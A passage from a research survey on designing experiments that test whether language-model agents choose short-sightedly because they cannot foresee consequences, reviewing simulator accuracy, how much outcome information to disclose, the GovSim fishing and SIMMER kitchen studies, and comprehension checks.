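Mei and colleagues conclude that the models understand immediate changes but not long procedures. The figures give this weaker support than they appear to. Guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks, while a plan has to be written from scratch, so the accuracies aren't comparable. The planning task also tests whether a model knows the right procedure, which is different from predicting what a given action would cause. Tutorials improved the plans substantially, but each plan was graded against a tutorial from the same collection, so the planner could consult something close to the reference answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the grading and was also one of the three planners.

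In an experiment more relevant to forecasts, Mei and colleagues varied how many steps the simulator looked ahead, from one to four, and measured how often the agent completed its task. With WebDreamer, success stopped improving and then fell beyond two steps. When the simulator had access to tutorials, success rose until about three steps. Gu and colleagues had found one step best in their tests. At two or three steps, WebDreamer tended to simulate helpful next actions that the predicted page did not offer. It was in effect assuming a continuation policy that no agent could follow, so every option seemed to lead to a good outcome.

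Errors also accumulate because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem. A simple bound shows how quickly it can grow. Suppose the simulator goes wrong with probability at most δ at each step, and every predicted reward after that may be off by up to R. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is at most tδ, so the expected error in the total over H steps is at most

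δR(1 + 2 + … + H) = δRH(H + 1)/2.

Going from 5 steps to 10 raises this limit from 15δR to 55δR. Holt and colleagues use a similar bound for discounted rewards, in which the loss from one-step errors grows with 1/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 makes that term four times as large.

Training a simulator on the environment can make δ very small. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to predict the next state in the simulated household ALFWorld. Given three examples, it was exactly right 77% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model they trained on 40,000 runs, was right 99.9% of the time. If errors were independent, the first model would get five steps in a row right about 27% of the time, and the second over 99% of the time.

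Li and colleagues also had agents choose their actions inside the trained simulator, then replayed those actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as when the agents worked directly in the real environment. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with varied search results, they succeeded only 67% as often. Starting the simulation from real search results raised this figure for one agent from 56% to nearly 100%, so the experimenter should use real observations for as much of the forecast as possible.

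The simulator was less reliable for weaker agents, whose actions differed more from those in its training data. This is a problem for a test of short-sightedness, which needs accurate forecasts of what follows a bad choice. The runs of a capable agent may include few bad choices for a simulator to train on. Li and colleagues found that training on runs from several agents helped. In a simulated science laboratory, it raised the figure for GPT-4o-mini from 49% to 81%.

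Newer models can still miss delayed effects when they act as simulators without special training. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the current state of a software environment, an action, and the code that carries out the action. When the action changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they got the whole new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases. The scoring was strict, since one wrong value counted as failure and some values were clock times that no model could have predicted. In the main results, the models also answered without extended reasoning, and more capable models have appeared since.

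The models often missed side effects, even when they correctly predicted the message that the agent would see. This is more worrying than the error rate, because delayed losses frequently begin as side effects, like the fall in orders after a short delivery in the wholesale simulation. A simulator that misses these side effects will leave out the later losses that its forecast is meant to show the agent.

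An experimenter who has to use a simulator should therefore first compare its predictions with real outcomes, for both the good and the bad option and over as many steps as the experiment covers. A simulator that is reliable for only two or three steps can't supply the payment that B makes after five. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, reports that language models also have particular trouble with arithmetic, so ordinary code should calculate the payments.

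### How much to tell the agent

Experimenters can use the same rollout to tell the agent anything from a little about the next day to which action to take. The table shows five levels of disclosure for the option of skipping maintenance, where a program takes the later actions and never services the machine.

| Information | Text about skipping | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | "Tomorrow the machine runs with a worn bearing." | Foresee the breakdown, work out its cost, weigh it against the saving |
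| Full sequence of states | "The bearing is worn until day 5, and the machine breaks down on day 6." | Work out the cost and weigh it against the saving |
| Reward at each step | "You gain 10 today, nothing on days 2 to 5, and lose 30 on day 6." | Weigh the later loss against the saving |
| Total reward | "You lose 20 in total." | Pick the option with the higher total |
| Recommendation | "Do the maintenance." | Decide whether to comply |

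Telling the agent only the next state is not enough for this test. An agent that can't predict as far ahead as day 6 still won't foresee the breakdown, so if its choice doesn't change, we learn little about its preferences.

Telling the agent only an option's total reward gives it more help than foresight alone would. An agent with a discount factor of 0.6 values the loss of 30 five days later at about 2.3, so if it knows the reward at each step, it still prefers to skip maintenance. Given only the total of −20, it has no delay to discount and will probably choose maintenance. The experimenter would then mistake a short-horizon preference for limited foresight. A total also removes the need to add the rewards, so an agent that had foreseen both amounts but added them wrongly would switch as well.

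A recommendation makes the whole decision for the agent, which may follow it out of obedience, without knowing or caring what happens on day 6. The planning help that Rakhsha and colleagues gave their agents has this drawback.

Listing the reward at each step is usually best for the main test, because the agent no longer has to forecast but still has to weigh early rewards against late ones. The agent also learns how much reward it would lose in a breakdown. To find out whether that matters, the experimenter can show a separate group of runs the full sequence of states instead. If agents switch only when they see the rewards, they may have foreseen the breakdown but misjudged the loss.

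A language model's summary of rollouts can easily reveal more than the experimenter intended. Yu and colleagues put raw rollouts into a model's context, then had a model condense the resulting analysis into short explanations for training. Each explanation had to include why the agent rejected the other actions. Such explanations are useful for teaching an agent to plan, but in this test they would amount to recommending an action.

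### Chance, the end point and equal detail

Many outcomes are partly random. Suppose the neglected machine breaks down with probability one half. Skipping then loses 15 − 10 = 5 on average, but a single rollout shows either a gain of 10 or a loss of 20. Half the time, an agent that took that rollout as the forecast would have good reason to skip.

Several rollouts are better than one, but even ten can mislead the agent. Skipping looks profitable if three or fewer of the ten contain a breakdown, which happens about 17% of the time. With 100 rollouts, the chance of a misleading average falls below 0.1%. Interpreting 100 rollouts would be extra work for the agent, so the experimenter should count the outcomes and give the agent the distribution: "There is a 50% chance of a breakdown on day 6, which costs 30."

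When the consequences are given as a distribution, the agent's choice can also depend on its attitude to risk. If the chance of a breakdown were 30%, skipping maintenance would gain 1 on average, but a cautious agent might still choose maintenance. The prompt should therefore state that the goal is the highest average total, and the gap between the options should be wide enough that mild caution doesn't determine the choice.

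The forecast should run to the end of the task if possible. If the forecast for the machine ended on day 5, it would show only the gain of 10, and skipping would appear to have no downside. In a very long task, the experimenter can stop once the copies have reached the same state, because under the same continuation policy the earlier choice no longer affects later outcomes. The end point has to be the same for every option, and the forecast should include it.

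Every option also needs the same kind and amount of detail. If the forecast describes the breakdown in three sentences and the maintenance in three words, the agent may respond to the emphasis. Simulators that write freely tend to produce such differences. Gu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o padded its predictions with trivial details, such as changes to the web address. A fixed template that a program fills in with each day's reward prevents this. The template should include the zeros, because if days 2 to 5 are left out, the agent may think their rewards are unknown.

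For the same reason, the experimenter should not let the agent's confidence determine which options get a forecast. To save computation, one version of Mei and colleagues' system runs the simulator only when the agent proposes several different actions. An agent confident that it should skip maintenance would propose only that, so it would never see the forecast that might have changed its choice.

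## Experiments in which supplied outcomes changed the choice

In 2024, two groups of researchers gave language-model agents information about the consequences of their actions, and both groups' agents made much better choices. In a 2026 experiment, newer models showed a similar improvement when told to work out the consequences themselves. All three experiments lacked some of the comparison conditions needed to show that limited foresight was the cause.

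### Seeing the next web page

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, recorded how people carried out 100 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. They then gave a language model the user's request and the current page, and asked it to choose one of ten actions. One was the action a person had taken, and GPT-4o-mini had written the other nine as wrong answers. The model chose both with and without being shown the page that each action would lead to.

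When they weren't shown the pages that the actions would lead to, four models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) picked the same action as the person 49% of the time on average. Showing GPT-4o the pages raised its score from 53% to 73%. A 20-point gap over 100 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

In a separate test, the models saw the correct action and two pages, and had to pick the page the action would lead to. The wrong page was the most similarly worded one from the same task. The models were right 54.75% of the time on average, while guessing would give 50%. Limited foresight would explain why the models forecast badly but chose better once they had the outcomes. But the forecasting result may depend on the details of the test, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly beat guessing here and did much better on the similar task that Mei and colleagues used later.

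The resulting pages also contained facts that nobody could deduce from the previous page, such as whether a shop has an item in stock, so part of the improvement may not be due to looking ahead.

The instructions differed too. The prompt with the resulting pages included an instruction to consider which page was most promising and choose the action leading to it, while the other prompt included only an instruction to reason step by step. Some of the 20 points may come from the new instruction, which was never tested without the pages.

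Even if the pages caused the whole improvement, the result is not evidence of how much the models valued later outcomes. Every page was one step away, and the wrong actions offered no early reward, so an agent that cared only about the next step would have benefited as much from seeing the pages as a patient one.

Chae and colleagues also trained a simulator to describe the next page and used it with agents that carried out whole tasks. When GPT-4o-mini could revise an action after reading its predicted result, its success rate on map tasks rose only from 11.6% to 13.4%. When a separate model scored the predicted results of three actions and picked the best, the rate reached 22.3%. The first agent saw the predicted result of only one action, and the simulator's descriptions covered only about 43% of the real pages' content, so the small gain is not evidence that the agent ignored the future.

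### One sentence about a shared lake

The second 2024 experiment did include a conflict between early and late rewards. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. In its main scenario, five agents running on the same model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch, and the software removes all the catches at once. The agents then see what each of them caught and can discuss it. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends. The prompt gives each agent the goal of maximizing its income over many months but omits that a run ends after 12. Two other scenarios, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

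If the stock is h and the total catch is x, the stock recovers fully when

2(h − x) ≥ h,

so the agents can take up to half the fish. With a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 each. At this rate, each agent catches 120 tons in 12 months. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards. Eight of the 16 models did exactly that in every run, while GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o kept the lake going for all 12 months in all five of their runs.

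In further runs, Piatti and colleagues added to each agent's memory the warning that "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". The software replaced F with the current limit. This technique, universalization, comes from moral philosophy and means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it.

With the sentence, groups survived 4 months longer on average, each agent gained 29 more units, and efficiency rose by 24 percentage points. Efficiency is the total catch as a share of the maximum, which is 120 units per agent, so the last two figures are the same result in different units. The averages leave out two cases where the agents already lasted all 12 months without the sentence.

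The effect depended heavily on the scenario. Averaging the results for each model gives a gain of 6.0 months for the lake, 3.8 for the pasture and 3.1 for the river. Llama-3-70B gained 11 months at the lake and on the river, but none on the pasture, where it still used up all the grass in the first month.

### Could the agents have worked it out?

Piatti and colleagues suggest that most models failed because they could not simulate the long-term effects of greedy actions. They tested this with four kinds of short question, 150 of each. For each kind, they calculated R², the share of the variation in survival time between models that is explained by the models' scores on those questions.

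- What will next month's stock be if every agent catches a given amount? (R² = 0.69)
- How much would you catch this month? An answer was correct if it was within the sustainable limit. (R² = 0.92)
- What is the most that each agent can catch without shrinking the stock, if all catch the same amount? (R² = 0.76)
- What is the most that each agent can catch, with no assumption given about the others? (R² = 0.82)

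The highest correlation is the least informative, because the second question is almost the same as the one agents answer every month in the simulation. The other correlations are also weak evidence of causation. More capable models tend to do better at most things, so many unrelated skills would probably correlate with survival too.

Individual models are more revealing. The table gives results for the lake, with the first three questions as percentages of correct answers.

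| Model | Predicts next month's stock | Calculates the limit | Chooses a sustainable catch | Months without the sentence | Months with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52 | 9 | 0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 61 | 30 | 5 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68 | 61 | 1 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16 | 100 | 4 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 78 | 94 | 45 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 97 | 53 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

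Claude 3 Haiku fits the explanation well, because it could rarely calculate the limit and stopped overfishing when the sentence supplied it. Llama-3-70B fits it badly, because it calculated the limit correctly every time when asked. Yet it chose a sustainable catch only 4% of the time, and it still gained 11 months when given the limit. Its forecasts of next month's stock were poor, so it may have lacked some of the necessary foresight, but it seems to have overfished mainly because it didn't calculate the limit unless asked.

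Similarly, Claude 3 Opus calculated the limit correctly in every question about the river, but its agents ruined the water in the first month of every run. Piatti and colleagues did not test this model with the added sentence because of the cost.

### What else the sentence gave the agents

An agent with perfect foresight may still overfish, because the best catch depends on what the other four do. If the agent expects the fishing to go on indefinitely and has a monthly discount factor of γ, catching 10 tons every month has a discounted value of 10/(1 − γ).

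- If it expects the others to copy its choice, the alternative is 20 tons once. Restraint is better when γ is above 0.5.
- If it expects the others to take 10 tons whatever it does, it could grab the remaining 60 tons now. Restraint then beats grabbing them only when γ is above about 0.83.
- If it expects the others to empty the lake this month, it should take as much as it can, however patient it is.

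The added sentence could change these expectations. It gave all five agents the same number before the first catch, when they could not yet talk. Many groups destroyed the lake with that first catch, so the agents may have needed a number to agree on more than they needed a forecast. The words "if everyone" may also have suggested a fair share that each agent ought to respect.

The sentence also led GPT-4o's agents to catch more when they had been catching too little. Without it, they kept the lake healthy but caught only about 71 tons each out of a possible 120. With it, they caught 117. The agents could have raised their catch because they understood the forecast or because they copied the number 10. A placebo sentence with the number but no consequence would help separate these explanations, as would a reversed condition in which the lake refills however much the agents catch.

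The sentence was also an incomplete forecast. It covered one month and indicated only whether the stock would grow or shrink. The agents still had to work out how a smaller stock would harm them later.

### The reproduction and newer models

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the lake experiment with eight of the original models and four others. They ran each version three times. The table shows the average number of months the fish lasted.

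| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (new) | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (new) | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini (new) | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (new) | 12.0 | 12.0 |

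The main result held up. Curvo and colleagues' figures show that Qwen2.5-7B did much better with the sentence, though their text says it did worse. Only one of its three runs lasted the full 12 months. GPT-4o again raised its catch, from 71 to 116 tons per agent.

Curvo and colleagues also tested a version in which the agents, instead of sharing fish, lived in a house where rubbish piled up and had to spend effort taking it out. They describe the two problems as mathematically equivalent. Without any forecast, GPT-4o-mini lasted all 12 months in the rubbish version, compared with one month in the fishing version. Both Llama-3 models also lasted all 12 months. The researchers suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Changing the story improved the results as much as adding the forecast did, so the size of the improvement in the fishing version is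 poor evidence that information about the future caused it.

In another variation, a single GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents. It typically overfished in the first month and cut back after the others pointed out the danger to the lake. All three runs lasted 12 months. The other agents in effect supplied the consequences of overfishing, but they also proposed a limit of 10 tons and put social pressure on the agent that had exceeded it.

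Researchers were still using GovSim in 2026, often for other purposes. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to study how relationships between agents affect cooperation, with models including GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves out the universalization sentence because it gives agents the reasoning that a coordination method is supposed to produce. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) repeats the explanation that most models failed because they reasoned poorly about the long term. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which agents managed a shared resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences.

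Other recent work suggests that foresight is less decisive. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents managing a fishery wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. Extended reasoning only partly solved this problem. Some of the laws would have removed members of the group, so agents may have rejected them for reasons unrelated to foresight.

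The original experiment and the reproduction used models that are now old, so the gain of 4 months is not an estimate of how a current agent would respond.

### Telling a model to simulate a kitchen

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested more recent models on 100 cooking tasks. Each model received a list of objects and the rules for every action, including what it requires and changes. The model then wrote a complete plan, which a program carried out in a simulated kitchen.

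The program recorded two kinds of failure. An immediate failure, such as picking up an egg with full hands, breaks a rule at that step. A latent failure, such as preparing salad on an unwashed board used for raw chicken, goes unnoticed at the time and causes harm later.

A second prompt told the models to imagine the effects of each step before adding it to the plan, and to revise any step that would cause trouble. Lu and colleagues call this counterfactual foresight simulation. The models did not receive any computed outcomes, so this prompt did not test the effect of supplying consequences. The table shows the average number of failures per plan.

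| Model | Immediate, plain prompt | Immediate, told to simulate | Latent, plain prompt | Latent, told to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.75 | 0.47 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.64 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.97 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.88 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.44 | 4.38 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 4.42 | 4.12 | 1.73 | 1.32 |

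Latent failures fell by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. But with the second prompt, Lu and colleagues also raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high and turned on extended thinking for Claude Opus 4.6. The other four models kept the same settings, and their latent failures fell by only 16% to 26%. The instruction probably helped, but much of the larger improvement in the first two models may have come from the extra reasoning. The size of GPT-5.4's improvement is also unclear, because the main results show a drop of 0.77 latent failures per plan, while the paper's significance test gives 0.58.

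The second prompt also named typical hazards, including shared cutting boards and uncooked eggs. To see which part of the prompt mattered, Lu and colleagues tested its components separately on GPT-5.4. Asking the model to keep track of the kitchen's state cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 but left latent failures almost unchanged, at 1.13. Asking it instead to check for hazards cut latent failures to 0.55 but immediate failures only to 1.57.

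A reminder about specific dangers may therefore account for much of the improvement. In another condition, the models wrote a plan first and then reviewed it against a checklist that covered raw meat, washing and appliances. This reduced latent failures to 0.40 for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.6, about the same as with step-by-step simulation. The review helped the other models much less, and Gemini 3 Flash had more latent failures after it than before.

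Lu and colleagues also tried two methods that gave GPT-5.4 an accurate update on the kitchen after every action. Immediate failures nearly disappeared, falling to 0.06 and 0.28 per plan. But latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 and 1.91, because the updates didn't show delayed harm and the extra actions created more chances to cause it. Accurate information about the next step can therefore help an agent avoid mistakes at that step without preventing later harm, so the web-page result may not extend to decisions with delayed consequences.

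### Comparisons the experiments lacked

All three results count against the idea that these models chose badly only because they were indifferent to the consequences. An indifferent agent would have little reason to change its choice after seeing a preview of the next page or a warning about fish. The results are much weaker evidence that limited foresight caused the bad choices, because each experiment left out comparisons that could have ruled out other explanations.

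| | Chae and colleagues | Piatti and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes supplied | The page after each action | Whether the stock will shrink | None |
| Furthest outcome described | One step ahead | One month ahead | None |
| Early reward for the worse choice | No | Yes | No |
| Instruction to think ahead, without outcomes | No | No | Yes |
| Placebo condition | No | No | No |
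| Reversed condition | No | No | No |

Only the lake experiment offered an early reward for the worse choice, so only it could provide evidence about short-horizon preference. If the sentence worked as a forecast, the agents that stopped overfishing cared a fair amount about later months. If it worked by giving them a number to agree on, the result is little evidence of how they valued the future. More complete forecasts would not guarantee a clearer result, since some agents with access to exact simulators have not improved.

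An experimenter could remove much of the uncertainty in GovSim by replacing four of the agents with programs that always catch 10 tons. If every version of the prompt said so, the remaining agent would not have to guess what the others will do. The experimenter could then tell the agent what its monthly income would be under each possible plan, such as 60 tons now and nothing later, or 10 tons every month until the end.

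## Checking that the agent understood and used the information

A forecast can change an agent's choice only if the agent reads it correctly and uses it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models, which work with images as well as text, a simulator for trying out actions before taking them. Six did worse on average with the simulator, and only two did better.

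### An accurate simulator that rarely helped

The models controlled agents in four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, finding a target in simulated rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The simulator in these tasks was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

Each model ran in three modes. With no access, the prompt never mentioned the simulator. With optional access, the agent could use it at any turn. With forced use, the prompt instructed the agent to simulate its actions before taking them. The table gives average success rates for five of the models, and its last column shows how often they used the simulator when it was optional.

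| Model | No access | Optional access | Forced use | Runs with at least one simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | over 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

GPT-5 seldom used the simulator, and its average hardly changed. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every run and succeeded less often. Under forced use, all nine models did worse on average than with no access. On the frozen lake, however, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% with no access to 89% with optional access and 91% with forced use.

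The models also answered questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it when it was optional, and optional access changed no model's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

To find out what went wrong, Qian and colleagues read 60 cases in which the simulator seemed to have helped or hurt, drew up a list of reasons, and had GPT-4o label the remaining cases. They sort the failures into three groups:

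- **Choosing what to simulate.** Agents ran simulations they didn't need, or skipped ones that would have helped.
- **Interpreting the result.** Vague requests produced ambiguous images, which the models then misread. This was the main problem in the image questions.
- **Acting on the result.** Agents repeated the same actions or kept making new plans without getting anywhere. This was the main problem in the four agent tasks.

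GPT-4o's main label matched the human label in 82% of the 60 cases. Agreement on other cases could be lower, because the list of reasons came from those same 60 cases.

A bigger problem is that many of the changed results didn't come from using the simulator. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used it in only 0.3% of the room-navigation runs, but 31% of its results there differed from those with no access, about half for the better and half for the worse. Nearly all of these differences must have come from the changed prompt or from ordinary variation between runs. Each model attempted each case only once per mode, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

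### Why the study does not test supplied consequences

The agents had to decide when to use the simulator and what to simulate. An agent that never runs a simulation receives no forecast, so we can't tell from its choices how it would respond to one. In the image questions, the models mostly used the simulator to confirm a single guess. An agent that did the same when choosing between A and B might simulate only A, see the payment of 10, and never learn that B pays 20 later.

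The agents also received each simulation's results as at most three images and had to work out what the images meant for the task. The prompt described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", which gave them a reason to doubt predictions that were accurate.

Each run had a limit of 15 turns, and in the published algorithm a simulation takes up a turn. Under forced use, GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations and 14.4 turns per run, which left about two turns for real actions, compared with 9.3 when it had no access to simulation. Its fall from 27% to 4% may therefore be mostly due to having too few turns to act.

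Runs with more simulations succeeded less often, which Qian and colleagues take as a sign of unresolved confusion. But harder cases probably lead agents to run more simulations, and they are also more likely to end in failure. Failed runs also tend to last longer, which leaves more time for simulations. An experimenter would have to set the number of simulations at random for each case to measure their effect.

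Telling the agent the consequences avoids these problems, as long as doing so uses none of the agent's turns. The agent may still misread them, so the experimenter needs to check that it understood them.

### Four questions in order

A comprehension check tests whether the agent can restate and use the supplied consequences. Before studying how three models played a repeated game, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, checked the models' comprehension with questions about the rules, what had happened in particular rounds, and running totals. The models answered most kinds of question correctly at least 80% of the time. *Indirect tipping* (2026) used the same kinds of question to screen models for a study of how conventions spread among agents. Those models also did well overall, but most had trouble counting a player's earlier choices, and they often confused the two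 players.

For options A and B, the experimenter can ask four questions of increasing difficulty.

| Check | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restate | "According to the text, what does each option pay, and when?" | A: 10 now. B: 2 now and 20 after five steps |
| Match | "Which option pays 20 after five steps?" | B |
| Add | "What does each option pay in total over the six remaining steps?" | A: 10. B: 22 |
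| Compare | "Which option is better for someone who wants the largest total over those steps?" | B |

The first wrong answer shows roughly where the agent's understanding failed. Asking the agent to restate the information is the weakest check, since an agent can copy a sentence without being able to use it.

The comparison isn't enough on its own either, because an agent can name the better option despite misreading the forecast. Suppose it thinks that B pays 20 at each of the next five steps. It values B at 102 and correctly names B as better. In the reversed condition, where the late payment is only 5, the same misreading makes B seem worth 27. The agent then picks B over A's 10, and the experimenter may conclude that it treats every forecast as a hint to be patient. Asking the agent for the totals would reveal the misreading.

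The comparison question includes a goal so that an impatient agent can also answer it correctly. If an agent answers B and then picks A, it has probably understood the forecast and has either a different preference or a knowing-doing gap. The four questions don't measure what the agent itself expects to happen, so that requires a belief check.

With only two options, an agent that guesses will get the comparison right half the time. The experimenter should therefore repeat the questions with different payments, including some that make A better, and list the options in both orders.

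### Asking on a copy of the conversation

Asking an agent a question can change its next choice. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 played a game in which two players gain by picking the same option but each prefers a different one. Its partner alternated between the options. GPT-4 could predict the partner's moves correctly from round 5, yet it kept choosing its preferred option. When the experimenters made it predict the partner's move before each choice, it began to alternate too, from round 6.

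Asking an agent to restate the facts can itself improve its performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, GPT-4o's scores on a test with long texts rose by up to 4% when it first recited the relevant passages. If the experimenter asked for a restatement before the real choice, the agent would get help using the forecast as well as the forecast itself.

The solution is to ask the questions on copies of the conversation:

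1. Give the agent the forecast and save the conversation just before the choice.
2. Let the agent choose in the original conversation.
3. Make a new copy of the saved conversation for each question, and ask the question there instead of asking for a choice.
4. Record the answer and delete the copy.

Each question needs its own copy of the agent, because working out the totals would help it with the comparison. The copies should be made before the agent chooses, since an agent that has already picked A may adjust its answers to justify it.

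Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, use this method in simulated conversations where one model tries to persuade another. After each reply, they copy the second model's context, add a yes-or-no question, and calculate a score: the probability that the model's next token is "yes" minus the probability that it is "no". They then discard the copy so that the question doesn't affect the conversation.

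Reading the answer from a single token takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't let the agent work out a sum before answering. For the addition and comparison checks, the agent should have as much room to reason as it has when choosing.

An agent may also read the same text differently on a copy than in the original, so the checks estimate how often a prompt is misread but can't establish what happened in a particular run. The experimenter therefore shouldn't discard individual runs because of wrong answers on the copies. Discarding runs only from the forecast condition would also make the comparison with the placebo unfair. It is better to revise the forecast in a pilot until the model passes the checks, and then keep every run. Fontana and colleagues revised their prompt this way, guided by Llama 2's answers.

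### Long rollouts and buried facts

Extra text can lower accuracy even on simple sums. One task in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* gave models the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. With about 7,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the values and the question, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 59% from a baseline of 96%. Its ability to recite the text exactly fell by only 8%, so a restatement check would have missed most of the problem. Stronger models did much better in a milder version of the test, where GPT-4o added the numbers perfectly even after 30,000 tokens of blank space.

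Irrelevant text can also make a model rely more on what it already knows. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, placed a passage that contradicted a model's trained knowledge inside irrelevant text of different lengths. As the irrelevant text got longer, two small models answered from their trained knowledge more often. An agent told about a breakdown it considers unlikely may therefore give it less weight in a long log than in a two-line forecast.

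Facts in a text are harder to use when the model has to connect them to something it remembers. Fu and colleagues asked about the favourite thing of a certain book's author, so the model had to recall the author's name and then find the matching fact in the text. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 93% to 67% when the text also contained three random facts. Its accuracy stayed near 99% when the question didn't require recall. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 98% even on the harder questions with three random facts.

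A forecast should be short and call each option by the name used in the list of choices. If it uses a phrase such as "the cheaper plan" instead, the agent has to work out which option that is, and an agent that gets this wrong will attribute the outcomes to the wrong options when weighing them.

### Tables, prose and sums

There is less evidence on whether agents use tables or prose more easily. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a study of 38 games, describes payoffs in sentences instead of a grid to limit the effects of format.

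*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) found a difference in GPT-4o's performance that looks like an effect of format. The model had to open one of two doors, one of which hid a tiger. It could first listen for the tiger, for a small penalty, and each sound pointed to the correct door 85% of the time. When a program gave it exact probabilities for the tiger's location, the model succeeded in 38 of 40 episodes. When it kept its own summary in prose, it opened a door immediately every time and succeeded in 32.

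But the model wrote the prose itself, so the prose may have been a worse summary as well as a different format. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned a fairer comparison, with the program's probabilities written as prose, but did not run it. The advantage is also uncertain because the model succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes in another set with exact probabilities. In a second task, about attacking a computer network, the average rewards did not differ clearly. To find out which format works better, an experimenter should put the same numbers in a table and in sentences, and run the comprehension checks on both.

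Addition causes errors more consistently, at least in older models. In an early version of their prompt, Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 add up its points from the record of earlier rounds, and it often got the total wrong. Its answers became nearly perfect once the prompt included the total.

The forecast in the main test still has to leave out totals, because a total doesn't show when the payments arrive. If the agent fails the addition check, the experimenter can instead use fewer payments or give the agent a calculator in every condition.

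### Outcomes shown as images

If the information includes images, the agent may also misread them. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) gave models the same mazes as text and as images. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking located objects correctly 77.5% of the time with text but only 27.1% with images. Adding a ruler to the images raised its accuracy with images to 77.9%. When the model could see the result of each move, it solved 84.4% of mazes from text and 46.7% from images. The proprietary models in the study solved at least 96.4% with either format.

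*Simulation to Rules* (2025) found that errors in recognising and locating objects were more common in visually busier tasks such as Sokoban, one of the four tasks that Qian and colleagues used. Some of their agents may therefore have failed to read the simulator's images, though the agents' low scores without access to the simulator suggest that they also struggled with the images of the real task.

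Current models read some images better than people do. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of questions about whether objects were within a given distance, compared with 71.3% for people, although the two groups saw different questions. Models do worse on other visual tasks. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best score for recognising text in images was 45.3%. On 61.8% of its counting questions, all eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added were wrong in every run.

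An experimenter can avoid most of this by describing outcomes in words. If the task requires images, the experimenter should ask the agent what each one shows as part of the restatement check.

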